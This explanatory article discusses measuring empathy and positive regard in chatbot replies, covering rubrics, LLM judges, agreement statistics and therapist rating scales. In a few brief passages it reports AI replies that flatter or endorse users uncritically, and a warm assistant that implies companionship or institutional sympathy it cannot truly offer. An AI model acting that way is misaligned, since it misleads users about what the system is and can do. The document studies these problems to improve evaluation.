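# Why empathy and positive regard in AI model outputs are hard to rate reliably

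## The qualities being rated and how agreement is measured

Expressed empathy is understanding of another person's feelings, shown in words, whether or not the speaker feels anything. Positive regard is warmth toward a person and acceptance of them. It is unconditional when it does not depend on what the person says or does. Both ideas come from psychotherapy, where the psychologist Carl Rogers made them central in the 1950s, and researchers have rated therapists on them since the 1960s. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, now want similar ratings for their models' replies.

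An invented example illustrates the difficulty. A user writes to a chatbot: "I told my sister I can't lend her money again, and now she won't speak to me. I feel like a terrible person." One reply is reassuring: "I'm so sorry, that sounds really painful. You're not a terrible person. You did the right thing, and she'll come round." Another is more probing: "You said no, and her silence feels like proof that you're bad. Had you ever refused her before?"

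A rater who looks for warmth will prefer the reassuring reply. A rater who looks for understanding may prefer the probing one, because it connects the sister's silence to the user's self-blame, while the reassurance would fit almost any family quarrel. Positive regard is no easier to rate. "You did the right thing" sounds accepting, but it approves of a decision, and a strict rater could object that regard based on approval is conditional. The question about earlier refusals might come across as interest or as cross-examination. Raters could therefore disagree about both qualities and still defend their scores.

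### Who rates, and what the scores are for

An observer rating comes from a third party who reads or hears the conversation, such as a clinician or a crowdworker. A client rating comes from the person who received the help, and the equivalent for an AI system is a user rating. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score another model's output, usually with a rubric. A rubric is the written scale and instructions that a rater or judge follows.

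Much of the evidence on chatbots comes from people outside the conversation. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026), a systematic review of empathy in patient care, notes as a limitation that the included studies relied on proxy measures rather than on the patients receiving the care. Results also depend on who is observing. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), lay raters often missed endorsement of the user that both expert annotators had marked.

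The rubrics for LLM judges are often short. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of simulated counselling in Japanese, uses LLMs to score the counsellor's attitude from 1 to 5, with half points allowed. A 1 describes a clinician who blames the client or imposes opinions, and a 4 describes one whose responses are accepting and empathetic in most cases. *I Understand How You Feel* (2026), which concerns dialogue systems for emotional support, splits the judge's task into five checks: whether a reply acknowledges feelings, reflects the user's experience accurately, stays respectful and non-judgmental, conveys warmth, and keeps to safe boundaries. The first two checks are close to expressed empathy, and the next two are close to positive regard.

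Developers use such scores to compare models and can also use them to train models. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual uses of human feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of outputs, and their preferences train a reward model that then guides the LLM's training. Human labels also train safety classifiers and serve as the reference answers in benchmarks. A quirk in the raters' standards can therefore affect how the product behaves.

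Safety is another reason to rate empathy reliably. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, list harms that could follow from misjudging a model's skill, from ineffective support to emotional dependence and encouragement of delusions. They ask only how words may make someone feel, setting aside empathy as a personal trait, which leads to paradox when applied to an LLM. They argue for LLM judges partly because crowdworkers tend not to read complex guidelines and expert annotation is hard to scale.

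### Reliability, agreement and validity

In *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, Tinsley and Weiss (1975) insisted that inter-rater reliability and agreement are different properties. Inter-rater reliability is how far raters scoring the same material distinguish the items in the same way, while agreement is whether they give the same scores. Tinsley and Weiss complained that their fellow counselling researchers almost never reported agreement and sometimes borrowed reliability figures from other people's studies.

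The demonstration uses invented ratings of ten counsellors by three judges, on a nine-point scale of accurate empathy. The strictest judge gives scores from 1 to 5, the middle judge gives every counsellor two points more, and the most generous judge adds another two. All three put the counsellors in the same order, so reliability is perfect. Yet no two judges give any counsellor the same score, and their averages are 3, 5 and 7. Whether the group seems weak or strong in empathy therefore depends on which judge's scores someone sees.

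Whether that gap matters depends on how the ratings are used. If the same judge scores every model and the developer wants only a ranking, the judge's consistent harshness or leniency doesn't change the order. It matters a good deal if different judges score different models, or if a release rule requires replies to average at least 4. Tinsley and Weiss gave essentially this advice for counsellors.

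A score is valid if it measures the quality it is named after, and raters can agree closely on a score that isn't valid. Two raters who scored empathy by counting apologies, for example, would agree almost perfectly without measuring empathy. LLM judges can have a similar problem. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them on general tasks in which the judge picks the better of two answers. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, repeated its own verdicts almost perfectly, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, but it consistently favoured one position. When the researchers showed each pair in both orders, its choices were 19 percentage points away from an even split between the two positions.

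These test-retest figures are easy to mistake for inter-rater reliability. Tinsley and Weiss had already warned that three raters who disagreed completely could each have high test-retest reliability if they later repeated their own ratings.

A score's reliability limits its validity but does not guarantee it. In classical test theory, the correlation between a score and any outside measure cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. A reliability of 0.32 therefore caps that correlation at about 0.57, even if the rubric looks good.

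### The statistics

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which raters give the same score. It is easy to compute and understand, but it treats a small difference between scores the same as a large one, and raters will sometimes match by chance. Tinsley and Weiss discuss both faults.

Cohen's kappa, for two raters, removes the luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance.

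Weighted kappa also deals with near misses, by penalising large gaps more than small ones:

κ_w = 1 − (weighted disagreement observed) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Weighted kappa with the common quadratic weights counts a one-point gap between ratings as 1, a two-point gap as 4, and a four-point gap as 16. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, recommend the statistic for ordered scales, with a minimum sample of 20 to 100 cases depending on the length of the scale.

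The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variance in ratings that reflects differences between the items rated. It comes in several forms, and the important choice is whether a rater's general harshness or leniency counts as error:

ICC for consistency = V(items) / (V(items) + V(residual))

ICC for absolute agreement = V(items) / (V(items) + V(raters) + V(residual))

V stands for variance. V(raters) is the variance between the raters' general levels, and V(residual) is the remaining variance. For the strict, middle and generous judges above, V(items) is 2.22, V(raters) is 4 and V(residual) is 0, so consistency is 1.00 and absolute agreement is 0.36. Tinsley and Weiss report 0.18 for the version that counts level differences as error. They used an older one-way formula, which doesn't account for the same three judges having rated everybody. The same thirty ratings can therefore yield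 an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 1.00, 0.36 or 0.18, so readers need to know which form a paper used. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018), in *On the usefulness of interrater reliability coefficients*, likewise found that different coefficients gave different values on the same data.

Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of the group. It accepts any number of raters and can handle categories, ordered scales or numerical ones:

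α = 1 − (disagreement observed) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha counts differences in level as disagreement. For Tinsley and Weiss's three judges it comes to 0.17.

Reporting alpha beside a rank correlation can show whether raters differ in how harshly they score or in which samples they consider better. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of LLMs for the German public sector, reported both for three LLM judges scoring 200 samples. If the judges had differed only in harshness, alpha would have been low and the rank correlation high. The two were nearly identical, and both were low on the weaker metrics, so on those metrics the judges disagreed about which samples were better, and adjusting for harshness would not have fixed that.

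### The usual cut-offs

Researchers usually translate these numbers into words. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) introduced the best-known labels for kappa to discuss one example, in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis.

| Statistic | Common reading |
|---|---|
| Kappa | below 0 poor; 0 to 0.20 slight; 0.21 to 0.40 fair; 0.41 to 0.60 moderate; 0.61 to 0.80 substantial; above 0.80 almost perfect |
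| ICC | below 0.40 poor; 0.40 to 0.59 fair; 0.60 to 0.74 good; 0.75 and above excellent |
| Krippendorff's alpha | below 0.67 too low to rely on; 0.67 to 0.79 enough for tentative conclusions; 0.80 and above reliable |

These cutoffs are conventions with no mathematical basis for a boundary at 0.40 or 0.67, and Landis and Koch called their own divisions "clearly arbitrary". The scales also differ from one another. A value of 0.65 is "substantial" as a kappa but falls short as an alpha, although the two statistics often give almost the same value on the same data. Kumar and colleagues report the traditional kappa labels, but because those labels are arbitrary, they use the agreement among their own experts as the benchmark for other raters. This is a fairer test of an LLM judge because it doesn't require more agreement than specialists reach. However, if the experts agree poorly, matching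 them is not much of an achievement.

### When nearly every reply scores high

Current chatbots seldom answer a distressed user with open contempt, so a sample of their replies may contain many good ones and very few bad ones. This imbalance distorts measures of agreement between raters.

Suppose two raters each label 100 replies "high" or "low" in empathy. Both say high for 88 replies and both say low for 2. They disagree on the other 10, and each rater says high for 5 of those. Agreement is 90%. Each rater has called 93 replies high and 7 low, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.87. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23, which Landis and Koch label "fair".

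If the raters still disagree on 10 replies but agree that 45 are high and 45 are low, agreement stays at 90%, but chance agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.80.

The same thing happens with real data. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, looked at two examiners who judged the left eyes of 60 dogs as fit or unfit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, but they both said unfit for only one of these, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rebalanced the data without changing the number of disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

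Some evaluators therefore report other measures. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of LLM judges, omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed. It instead reports raw agreement and two coefficients that skew affects less, Gwet's AC1 and PABAK. PABAK is a version of kappa calculated by doubling the observed agreement and subtracting 1. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both chance-corrected figures and raw agreement.

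For the 100 chatbot replies, PABAK is 0.80, which suggests much better agreement than the kappa of 0.23. But the low kappa reflects a real problem. At least one rater called 12 replies low, and the raters agreed on only 2 of those. This is little evidence that they can recognise an unempathic reply, which may be the main purpose of the ratings. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting positive and negative agreement, which show the problem by separating the categories. Here, agreement is 95% for "high" and 29% for "low". Kappa is also sensitive to small changes in the ratings. It would have been 0.39 if two of the replies that both raters called high had been ones that both called low.

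Skew can also be blamed too readily for a low kappa. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of LLM advice, reports a weighted kappa of 0.59 between two LLM judges and attributes part of the shortfall to skewed labels, citing a higher AC1 of 0.72. But the judges flagged 31% and 20% of the cases, a much milder skew than 93 to 7. Kappa was most stable in Kowalska and colleagues' simulations when the more common label made up no more than about 75% of cases, so some of the shortfall probably reflects real disagreement between the judges.

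Chance agreement does not explain every gap between raw agreement and kappa. Norman and colleagues report raw agreement of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.51 between their best judge and human labels on a benchmark where the options are answer A, answer B or a tie. With a one-in-three chance of matching, raw agreement of 0.85 would give a kappa of about 0.77. The raw figure excludes items that humans called ties, so the two numbers cover different sets of verdicts.

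Scales with many points have the same problem, where it is called restricted range. In the ICC formula, if the residual variance stays at 0.5 while the variance between items falls from 2 to 0.25, consistency drops from 0.80 to 0.33, though the raters are exactly as precise as before. Tinsley and Weiss gave a similar example, in which three judges rate ten counsellors using only 3s, 4s and 5s. The judges' scores lie within a point of each other for seven of the ten counsellors, yet the ICC is about zero. The counsellors might really be alike, or the judges might be avoiding the ends of the scale. To find out which, Tinsley and Weiss advised having the judges rate people known to differ.

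Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured how much a restricted range of quality can lower a reliability coefficient. An LLM judge marked short science answers against ten-point checklists and got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. Zhu then simulated a judge with the same error rate on sets of answers that varied more or less in quality. KR-20, which measures how consistently the checklist items rank the answers, ranged from 0.01 for the most uniform answers to 0.68 for the most varied. KR-20 is not an inter-rater coefficient, but restricted range affects it by the same mechanism. A low coefficient for an empathy judge is therefore hard to interpret without the spread of the scores, and two studies with different mixes of replies can report very different reliabilities for equally careful raters.

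### One rater or the mean of several

Single-rater reliability describes one person's score. Averaged reliability describes the mean of several people's scores, and it is higher because individual errors partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula links the two:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters in the average. With r = 0.32 and four raters, R = 1.28 / 1.96, or about 0.65. On the usual scale for ICCs, that moves the ratings from "poor" to "good", although no one has rated more carefully. Each additional rater raises R by less. Two raters give 0.48, three give 0.59, and reaching 0.80 takes nine. Tinsley and Weiss's rule was to report the figure that matches how the ratings will be used. If a developer will rely on one rater per reply, that figure is 0.32, even when four people took part in the reliability study.

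The formula assumes that every added rater is about as good as the others and that the raters' errors are independent. Four runs of one LLM judge do not have independent errors, since the same model and prompt can repeat the same mistake each time. Zhu similarly notes that one judge under one prompt supplies no variance of its own, so researchers cannot separate its errors from real differences between replies. To do so, they need trusted reference labels, or several judges or prompt wordings.

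Human raters can violate the assumption too. Jafari and colleagues note that developers normally average ratings and treat disagreement as noise, and they argue that this goes wrong when raters hold different standards. For the message about the sister, if the rater who values warmth gives the reassuring reply 5 and the probing reply 2, and the rater who values understanding does the reverse, both replies average 3.5 even though neither rater thinks they are equally good.

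## What the definitions and scales ask a rater to judge

Most scales for rating therapists go back to a 1957 paper in which Carl Rogers set out six conditions for successful therapy. Three describe the therapist, who must be congruent (genuine, so that outward behaviour matches inner feeling), feel unconditional positive regard for the client, and understand empathically how things look to the client. The other three are that the therapist and client are in contact, that the client is anxious or vulnerable, and that the client perceives at least a little of the therapist's regard and understanding.

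Rogers stated that last condition in two ways. In 1957 he required the therapist to communicate the regard and understanding, but in *The Theory of Psychotherapy* (Rogers, 1959) he required the client to perceive them. A therapist may understand a client and say nothing, or say something perceptive that the client doesn't take in. The psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard later distinguished three things: empathic resonance in the therapist, expressed empathy as an observer sees it, and received empathy as the client reports it. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011) adopt his terms in *Empathy*.

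### What a transcript can show

An observer with a transcript can rate only the part of expressed empathy that appears in the words, because the transcript leaves out tone of voice and facial expression. The observer can't see the therapist's inner state, and the client's next message is only partial evidence of what the client perceived.

That next message can still change a rating. In *Empathic* (1975), Rogers described a man in an encounter group who had been making vaguely negative remarks about his father. The facilitator suggested that he might be angry, but the man didn't think so. When the facilitator suggested "dissatisfied", he said doubtfully that perhaps he was. When the facilitator tried "disappointed", the man agreed at once and said he had felt that way since boyhood.

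In 1959 Rogers defined empathy as the state of perceiving another person's frame of reference accurately, as if one were that person, without forgetting the "as if". By that definition, the facilitator's guess of "angry" was a mistake. In 1975 he instead described empathy as a process that included sensing meanings as they changed, frequently checking with the person whether one had sensed them correctly, and being guided by the answers. "Angry" was a reasonable first try under this description, because the facilitator offered it tentatively and then dropped it. A rater who saw only the first guess could not tell whether the facilitator would drop it.

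A rater can still judge a language model's words, checking whether a reply reflects the feeling the user described, misses an obvious one, or says more about the user than the message supports. Congruence is harder to rate in a model because it compares what someone says with what that person feels, and there is no agreed way to find out what a model feels, if anything. Even with therapists, observers had to infer a mismatch from signs such as a strained voice.

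Models do produce sentences about feelings and commitments, though, and a rubric has to tell raters how to treat them. In the 2026 workshop paper *Who Cares?*, Branch and Covaci gave the same messages to two assistants built on GPT-5.2. They instructed one to acknowledge feelings first, express care and present the task as shared, and the other to avoid emotional language. In one message, a user in crisis wrote that they hadn't slept for days and didn't want to call anyone. Both assistants urged the user to contact crisis services, but the warm one also offered to stay in the conversation while they took things one step at a time. Branch and Covaci object that this offer implies a companionship the system can't provide once the session ends.

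In Branch and Covaci's administrative example, a user asks a public-service chatbot about a rejected application. In the warm version of the reply, the chatbot says it is sorry that the user is dealing with this, although it represents the institution that rejected the application. One rater might credit that sentence as empathy, and another might mark it down as misleading. Branch and Covaci did not test how users reacted to either style, so their examples show only a problem for rubric writers.

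### Five scales for expressed empathy

Elliott and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed definition of empathy, and they distinguish three forms of it in therapy. A therapist can offer general support and compassion (empathic rapport), follow the client from moment to moment (communicative attunement), or understand how the client's history has shaped the way they see things (person empathy).

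Their case of Mark, an anxious would-be actor, shows how attunement and person empathy can diverge. The therapist followed Mark's panic closely in the first session, and he calmed down. But for several sessions the therapist did not take very seriously Mark's repeated suggestion that his early relationship with his parents mattered. A rater looking for attunement in those sessions would have found plenty, while one looking for person empathy would have found a gap.

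Scales settle such questions by defining what raters should count. The psychologist Charles Truax wrote the Accurate Empathy scale in the early 1960s, and his collaborator Robert Carkhuff later shortened it to five levels. Raters use the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI), which includes one rating for empathy, to check whether counsellors are practising motivational interviewing. This style of counselling is meant to help people find their own reasons to change. The newer Therapist Empathy Scale has nine items for therapy sessions. EPITOME is a framework for written peer support, which makes it the closest of the five to chatbot replies.

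| Scale | Material scored | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate Empathy (1 to 9) | Usually 2 to 5 minutes | Misses even obvious feelings | Catches every feeling at its exact strength |
| Carkhuff (1 to 5) | A short excerpt | Takes away from what the client expressed | Adds deeper feeling and meaning |
| MITI empathy (1 to 5) | About 20 minutes | Little attention to the client's perspective | Grasps what the client means but hasn't said |
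| Therapist Empathy Scale (nine items) | A session | Warmth, understanding and other qualities absent | The same qualities present throughout |
| EPITOME (three parts, 0 to 2) | One written reply | Component absent | Component present and specific |

*Relationship Between Therapist Response to Therapist-Relevant Client Expressions and Therapy Process* (Mitchell, 1971) reprints Truax's stages in full. At stage 1 the therapist seems "completely unaware of even the most conspicuous of the client's feelings". At stage 5 the therapist responds accurately to all the easily seen feelings and often inaccurately, though tentatively, to the rest. At stage 9 the therapist "unerringly responds to the client's full range of feelings".

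The highest and lowest stages are clear enough, but raters have to guess what was in the therapist's mind to tell several neighbouring stages apart. Stages 2 and 3, for example, differ in whether the therapist ignored a feeling or tried and failed to understand it, and either can produce a reply that doesn't mention the feeling. When a model wrote the reply, it is unclear what the rater would be guessing about.

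Carkhuff's version gives the rater a more concrete task, comparing the therapist's response with the client's own words. *The Relationship Between Therapist Accurate Empathy and the Success of Psychotherapy* (Stoffman, 1972) prints the five levels. At level 3, the response is "essentially interchangeable" with what the client expressed, in both feeling and meaning. Responses at levels 1 and 2 subtract from what the client expressed, and those at levels 4 and 5 add to it. The two scales rank therapists similarly, with a correlation of 0.89 cited in *Measuring the relationship conditions in person-centred and experiential psychotherapies* (Freire and Grafanaki, 2010).

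Carkhuff meant the shorter scale to be less ambiguous, but Stoffman's four raters still had to write their own rules. They decided that accuracy meant matching the client's intended message, and that a rater should not infer what was "really true" of the client. A therapist lost marks for bringing in the past. A response that added meaning but removed feeling got level 4. An honest "I don't understand" that sought clarification got level 2. On Truax's scale, a therapist who only acknowledges how hard it is to understand someone else can be at stage 5, which Carkhuff equates with level 3.

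The rule about intended messages also matters to a disagreement over how deep an empathic reply should go. Rogers wrote in 1975 that an empathic person senses meanings the other is scarcely aware of, but does not try to uncover feelings of which the other is totally unaware, since that would be too threatening. On Truax's scale, a therapist can earn a stage 8 rating by uncovering the client's "most deeply shrouded" feelings. Suppose a chatbot told the user who had refused her sister a loan, "Perhaps you've wanted to be free of her for years." A rater might find the reply very perceptive or presumptuous, and nothing in the user's message would show which it was. Truax does ask the therapist to be tentative at that stage, but a model can easily add "perhaps" to any guess.

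Elliott and colleagues object more broadly that the Truax and Carkhuff scales favour one kind of response, the empathic reflection, and so suit client-centred therapy better than other approaches. Truax's anchors are almost entirely about feelings, but Elliott and colleagues also mention that, by some accounts, at least 70% of Rogers's responses addressed the client's meaning and not their feelings.

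MITI coders rate how well the counsellor grasps, or tries to grasp, the client's perspective. An active attempt with modest success earns the middle score. The manual excludes warmth, acceptance and advocacy for the client from the empathy rating, whereas the Therapist Empathy Scale has items for warmth, concern and acceptance as well as understanding. A kind counsellor who doesn't understand the client would therefore get a low MITI empathy rating but could score fairly well on the Therapist Empathy Scale.

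The Therapist Empathy Scale grew out of work by the psychologist Jeanne Watson. Freire et al. (2014), in *Person centred and experiential psychotherapy scale*, report that Watson and Prosser reviewed the older measures and concluded that all of them missed the complexity of Rogers's definition. So Watson and Prosser's Measure of Expressed Empathy covers non-verbal behaviour and manner of speaking as well as words, which makes it more complete for rating video but awkward for text. In the nine-item version that Freire and Grafanaki describe, three items cover whether the voice is expressive, whether it conveys concern, and whether the therapist looks concerned. Someone adapting the measure for chatbots has to drop those items or let raters imagine a voice.

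EPITOME scores only what a written reply can contain. Its three components are emotional reactions (expressing warmth, compassion or concern), interpretations (communicating an understanding of the person's feelings or experiences) and explorations (asking about something the person hasn't said). Each gets 0 if absent, 1 if weak or generic and 2 if strong. For example, "I understand how you feel" is a weak interpretation because it doesn't name a feeling.

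### The same reply under two scales

The two replies to the user who refused her sister a loan show how much the choice of scale can matter. The reassuring reply was "I'm so sorry, that sounds really painful. You're not a terrible person. You did the right thing, and she'll come round." On EPITOME it would plausibly get 2 for emotional reaction, 2 for interpretation because it names a feeling, and 0 for exploration, which is 4 out of 6 if a developer adds up the scores.

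On Carkhuff's scale, the same reply looks like a 2, the level for responses that leave out some of what the person communicated. The user said she felt like a terrible person, and the reply contradicts that feeling instead of expressing an understanding of it.

The probing reply was "You said no, and her silence feels like proof that you're bad. Had you ever refused her before?" It expresses no emotional reaction, but its interpretation and its question are both specific, so it also totals 4 on EPITOME. It could reach level 4 on Carkhuff's scale, since it connects two things that the user had mentioned together but not linked. Stoffman's raters might then have lowered that rating because the question asks about the past.

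The two replies would thus get equal EPITOME totals but be two levels apart on Carkhuff's scale, even if both raters followed their instructions perfectly. EPITOME's separate scores keep more information than its total, since they show that one reply offers sympathy and the other asks a question. Adding those scores assumes that a point for sympathy is equivalent to a point for curiosity, which is not part of Rogers's definitions.

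### Positive regard

Stanley Standal introduced the term positive regard in his 1954 doctoral thesis at the University of Chicago, and Rogers adopted it and credited him. Rogers meant caring that was not possessive and that left clients free to feel whatever they felt. He contrasted it with a selective, evaluating attitude that accepts some parts of a person and rejects others.

Truax turned this into a five-stage scale and renamed it nonpossessive warmth. According to Freire and Grafanaki, the name changed because Truax and Carkhuff thought unconditionality contributed little to the outcome of therapy. But the stages still largely concern how conditional the therapist's warmth is. At stage 3 the therapist cares, but in a "semipossessive" way that makes the client's behaviour matter to the therapist, as in "I want you to get along at work". At stage 5 the therapist cares deeply, and "it does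 not matter to him how the patient chooses to behave".

Stage 1, the lowest, covers open negative regard, but also giving advice, telling patients what would be best for them, and "actively approving or disapproving" of their behaviour. Truax reasoned that all of these make the therapist the judge of the client. A chatbot that reassures a user by saying "You did the right thing" is expressing approval, so a strict rater could put the reply at the bottom of the scale. A rater who attended to its sympathetic tone would put it much higher. The scale has no good place for a reply that is both warm and evaluative, because it assumes that warmth increases as judgement decreases.

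Carkhuff's revision, which he called respect or positive regard, puts less weight on unconditionality and more on how much the helper values the person. Its description of the lowest level still mentions advice. Most users who bring a problem to a chatbot would probably like advice, so a developer who used either scale unchanged would penalise replies for giving it.

Regard is different from praise and agreement. Suppose a user writes, "I read my partner's messages while he slept because I was scared he was leaving." The reply "You had every right to" agrees with her, and "It's brave of you to admit it" praises her. A third reply disapproves of what she did but shows interest in her and accepts her fear: "I don't think that was fair to him, but I can hear how frightened you were. What did you think you'd find?" Truax's wording about approval and disapproval would count against all three,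 but on Rogers's account the third is the most likely to count as regard, because its interest in her doesn't depend on her having behaved well.

The Nondirective Client-Centered Rating System, which Freire and Grafanaki also review, separates agreement from empathy. Raters put each therapist response into one of five categories, including checking one's understanding of the client, agreeing with the client, and offering an opinion. Many chatbot rubrics do not make this distinction, and even experts disagree about how far a good reply may endorse what a user has done.

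### Level of regard and unconditionality

Barrett-Lennard concluded that unconditional positive regard was two variables, level of regard and unconditionality. For *Dimensions of therapist response as causal factors in therapeutic change* (1962), he built a questionnaire, now called the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, in which clients describe their therapists. It has separate scales for level of regard, unconditionality, empathic understanding and congruence. In the standard 64-item version, each scale has 16 items, half of them worded negatively, and clients answer from −3 to +3.

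In the items on level of regard, clients say whether the therapist is friendly and warm toward them or "just tolerates" them. In those on unconditionality, they say whether the therapist's opinion of them gets better or worse depending on how they are. A therapist who is equally cool toward a client whatever happens could score low on regard and high on unconditionality. One who is warm when the client makes progress and cold after a setback could show fairly high regard on average but be very conditional.

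The level of regard is how much regard a helper usually shows a client. Unconditionality is how little that regard changes with what the client says, especially when the client goes from saying something likeable to something unlikeable. A single reply shows the helper's regard after only one client message, so a rater who scores it for unconditionality is guessing how the helper would have responded if the client had said something else.

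*An Experiential Version of Unconditional Positive Regard* (Hendricks, 2021) describes a session in which the guess would have been wrong. The client, a man in his seventies who was usually depressed, fearful and angry, had come back from a holiday feeling more open. People at a retreat centre had told him he was of some value. Hendricks, his therapist, was pleased and reflected that the good feeling had to do with being among people who valued him. The client angrily called that a dead end, and Hendricks replied, "No, don't do that. Don't collapse."

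The reflection was accepting, and a rater who saw only that turn would have had no reason to mark it down. Hendricks's acceptance proved conditional when it changed with the client's mood. Even a long transcript may not contain such a moment, because some clients never say anything that tests their therapist.

This is easier to test with a model than with a therapist, because a developer can rerun a conversation with one message changed. In the earlier example, the user could say that she stole money from her sister instead of saying that she refused to lend her any, and raters could compare how accepting the replies are. Each version would need several replies, since a model's replies vary from run to run. Raters would also have to compare acceptance, not approval, because a reply that approved of the theft as warmly as the refusal would be consistent but not a good example of regard.

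If a model agrees with everyone, raters can't tell whether its warmth depends on that agreement, even if the warmth never drops. To judge whether the warmth is unconditional, they need some replies in which the model disagrees.

### Separate qualities or one good impression

Raters are supposed to judge empathy, regard and genuineness separately, using a scale for each. They may instead decide that a therapist is good overall and score all three accordingly, which is called the halo effect.

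High correlations between the scales are the usual evidence that they overlap. Mitchell used ratings of 56 therapists on Carkhuff's scales, each based on five three-minute excerpts from a first session. Empathy correlated 0.74 with warmth and 0.71 with genuineness, and warmth correlated 0.76 with genuineness. Mitchell then averaged the three into one "core condition" score, which was sensible for that study's purposes but shows how little the separate scales added.

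Other studies of the Truax scales found very different correlations. Freire and Grafanaki report that in a 1966 study by Truax and colleagues, warmth correlated negatively with empathy and genuineness, while two books from 1967 gave moderate positive correlations. They also report that *Interdependence of scales for the facilitative conditions* (Barrow, 1977), which used three types of correlation, found values of 0.85 to 0.93 for empathy, warmth and genuineness. They take this spread as a sign that the scales are neither very reliable nor very valid. Real differences between samples of therapists could explain some of the spread, but are unlikely to explain why some correlations were negative and others positive.

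A 1968 study by Shapiro gives more specific evidence about what empathy scores measure. Observers rated therapists on 18 pairs of opposites, such as understanding versus not understanding and good versus bad, and Shapiro compared these ratings with scores on the Truax scales. Accurate Empathy correlated 0.67 with understanding, which Truax cited in the scale's favour. The critics Rappaport and Chinsky pointed out that it correlated 0.71 with good versus bad, and that understanding correlated more strongly with the scales for warmth (0.87) and genuineness (0.73) than with the empathy scale.

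The difference between 0.67 and 0.71 is too small to show much on its own. The 0.87 is stronger evidence, since it means that the warmth scale tracked perceived understanding more closely than the scale built to measure it. Experiments in which raters scored therapists without hearing the clients led the same critics to suspect that raters were responding to some general quality of the therapist.

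Clients' ratings on Barrett-Lennard's questionnaire show a similar pattern, except for unconditionality. Elliott and colleagues cite a review of more than 20 studies in which empathy correlated on average 0.62 with congruence and 0.53 with level of regard, but only 0.28 with unconditionality, which is about 8% of variance in common. Clients who found a therapist understanding usually found that therapist warm and genuine too, but their empathy ratings were a weak guide to whether they thought the warmth had conditions. This supports Barrett-Lennard's decision to separate level of regard from unconditionality, and it means that an overall impression of warmth is a poor substitute for a rating of unconditionality. The correlation is low partly because the unconditionality scale was the least internally consistent of the four, at 0.74 against 0.84 to 0.91 for the others.

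Factor analysis identifies a small number of underlying dimensions that could explain a set of correlations. When researchers analyse total scores for the four scales, they typically find one global factor, and in one study empathy, congruence and regard all loaded on it at 0.87 or more. When they analyse individual items, empathy tends to emerge as a factor of its own. The item analyses are a better test of whether the scales measure separate dimensions, because there is little room for several factors to emerge from only four totals, but their results are mixed. Cramer's 1986 analysis recovered the four intended dimensions, but half the items did not clearly distinguish between them.

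Raters can also make distinctions within empathy. In 1982, Robert Elliott and colleagues designed a scale for single therapist responses, with separate ratings for components such as addressing the client's feelings and encouraging exploration. The components fell into two factors, one for depth and expressiveness and the other for empathic exploration, whereas a pure halo effect would have produced a single factor.

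A high correlation between scales doesn't prove a halo effect. Therapists who understand their clients may also tend to be warmer and more genuine, and Elliott and colleagues regard empathy as both a distinct quality and part of a larger one. The scales also overlap in their wording. Truax lists "actively offering advice" at the bottom of both Accurate Empathy and Nonpossessive Warmth, so a rater who keeps the two qualities entirely separate can still mark a therapist down on both for giving advice. Newer scales for text also have overlapping parts.

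To distinguish these explanations, researchers need replies that show one quality without another, such as warm replies based on a misreading of the user, or cool replies based on an accurate one. If raters give the warm but inaccurate replies high scores for empathy, neither a real link between the qualities nor shared wording about advice can explain those scores. Recordings of ordinary therapy may contain few such replies, but researchers can generate them with a language model.

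## How well trained observers agree about therapists

Published reliability figures for observers' ratings of therapist empathy range from about 0.5 to 0.9, or from "fair" to "excellent" on the usual scale for intraclass correlations (ICCs). These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many raters' scores each one is based on, what the raters saw or heard, and how much the therapists differed in empathy.

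### Empathy in recorded sessions

The highest figures come from the nine-item Therapist Empathy Scale. In *Development of the Therapist Empathy Scale*, Decker, Nich and colleagues (2013) had raters score 315 sessions by 91 therapists from a trial of training in motivational interviewing. The ICCs were 0.87 to 0.91, but it is unclear from the abstract whether they are for one rater or an average. If they were for the mean of two raters, one rater's reliability would be about 0.77 to 0.83.

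In *Formality in psychotherapy*, Lee, Chui and colleagues (2022) used the same scale in Hong Kong, where trained observers watched videos of Cantonese counselling sessions by 39 trainee therapists. Two observers scored 61 of the 156 sessions, and their averaged totals had a reliability of 0.90. By the Spearman-Brown formula, this corresponds to a reliability of about 0.82 for one observer.

During training, eight raters had scored eight practice sessions and reached an ICC of 0.79. Lee and colleagues don't state whether this is the reliability of one rater or of the mean of all eight. It more plausibly describes one rater, since it is close to the later result. If it describes the mean, one rater's reliability was only 0.32, and the raters must have improved a great deal in between.

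Empathy ratings on the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) tend to be less reliable. In *Rate My Therapist* (2015), a study of automated scoring, the human raters reached an ICC of 0.60.

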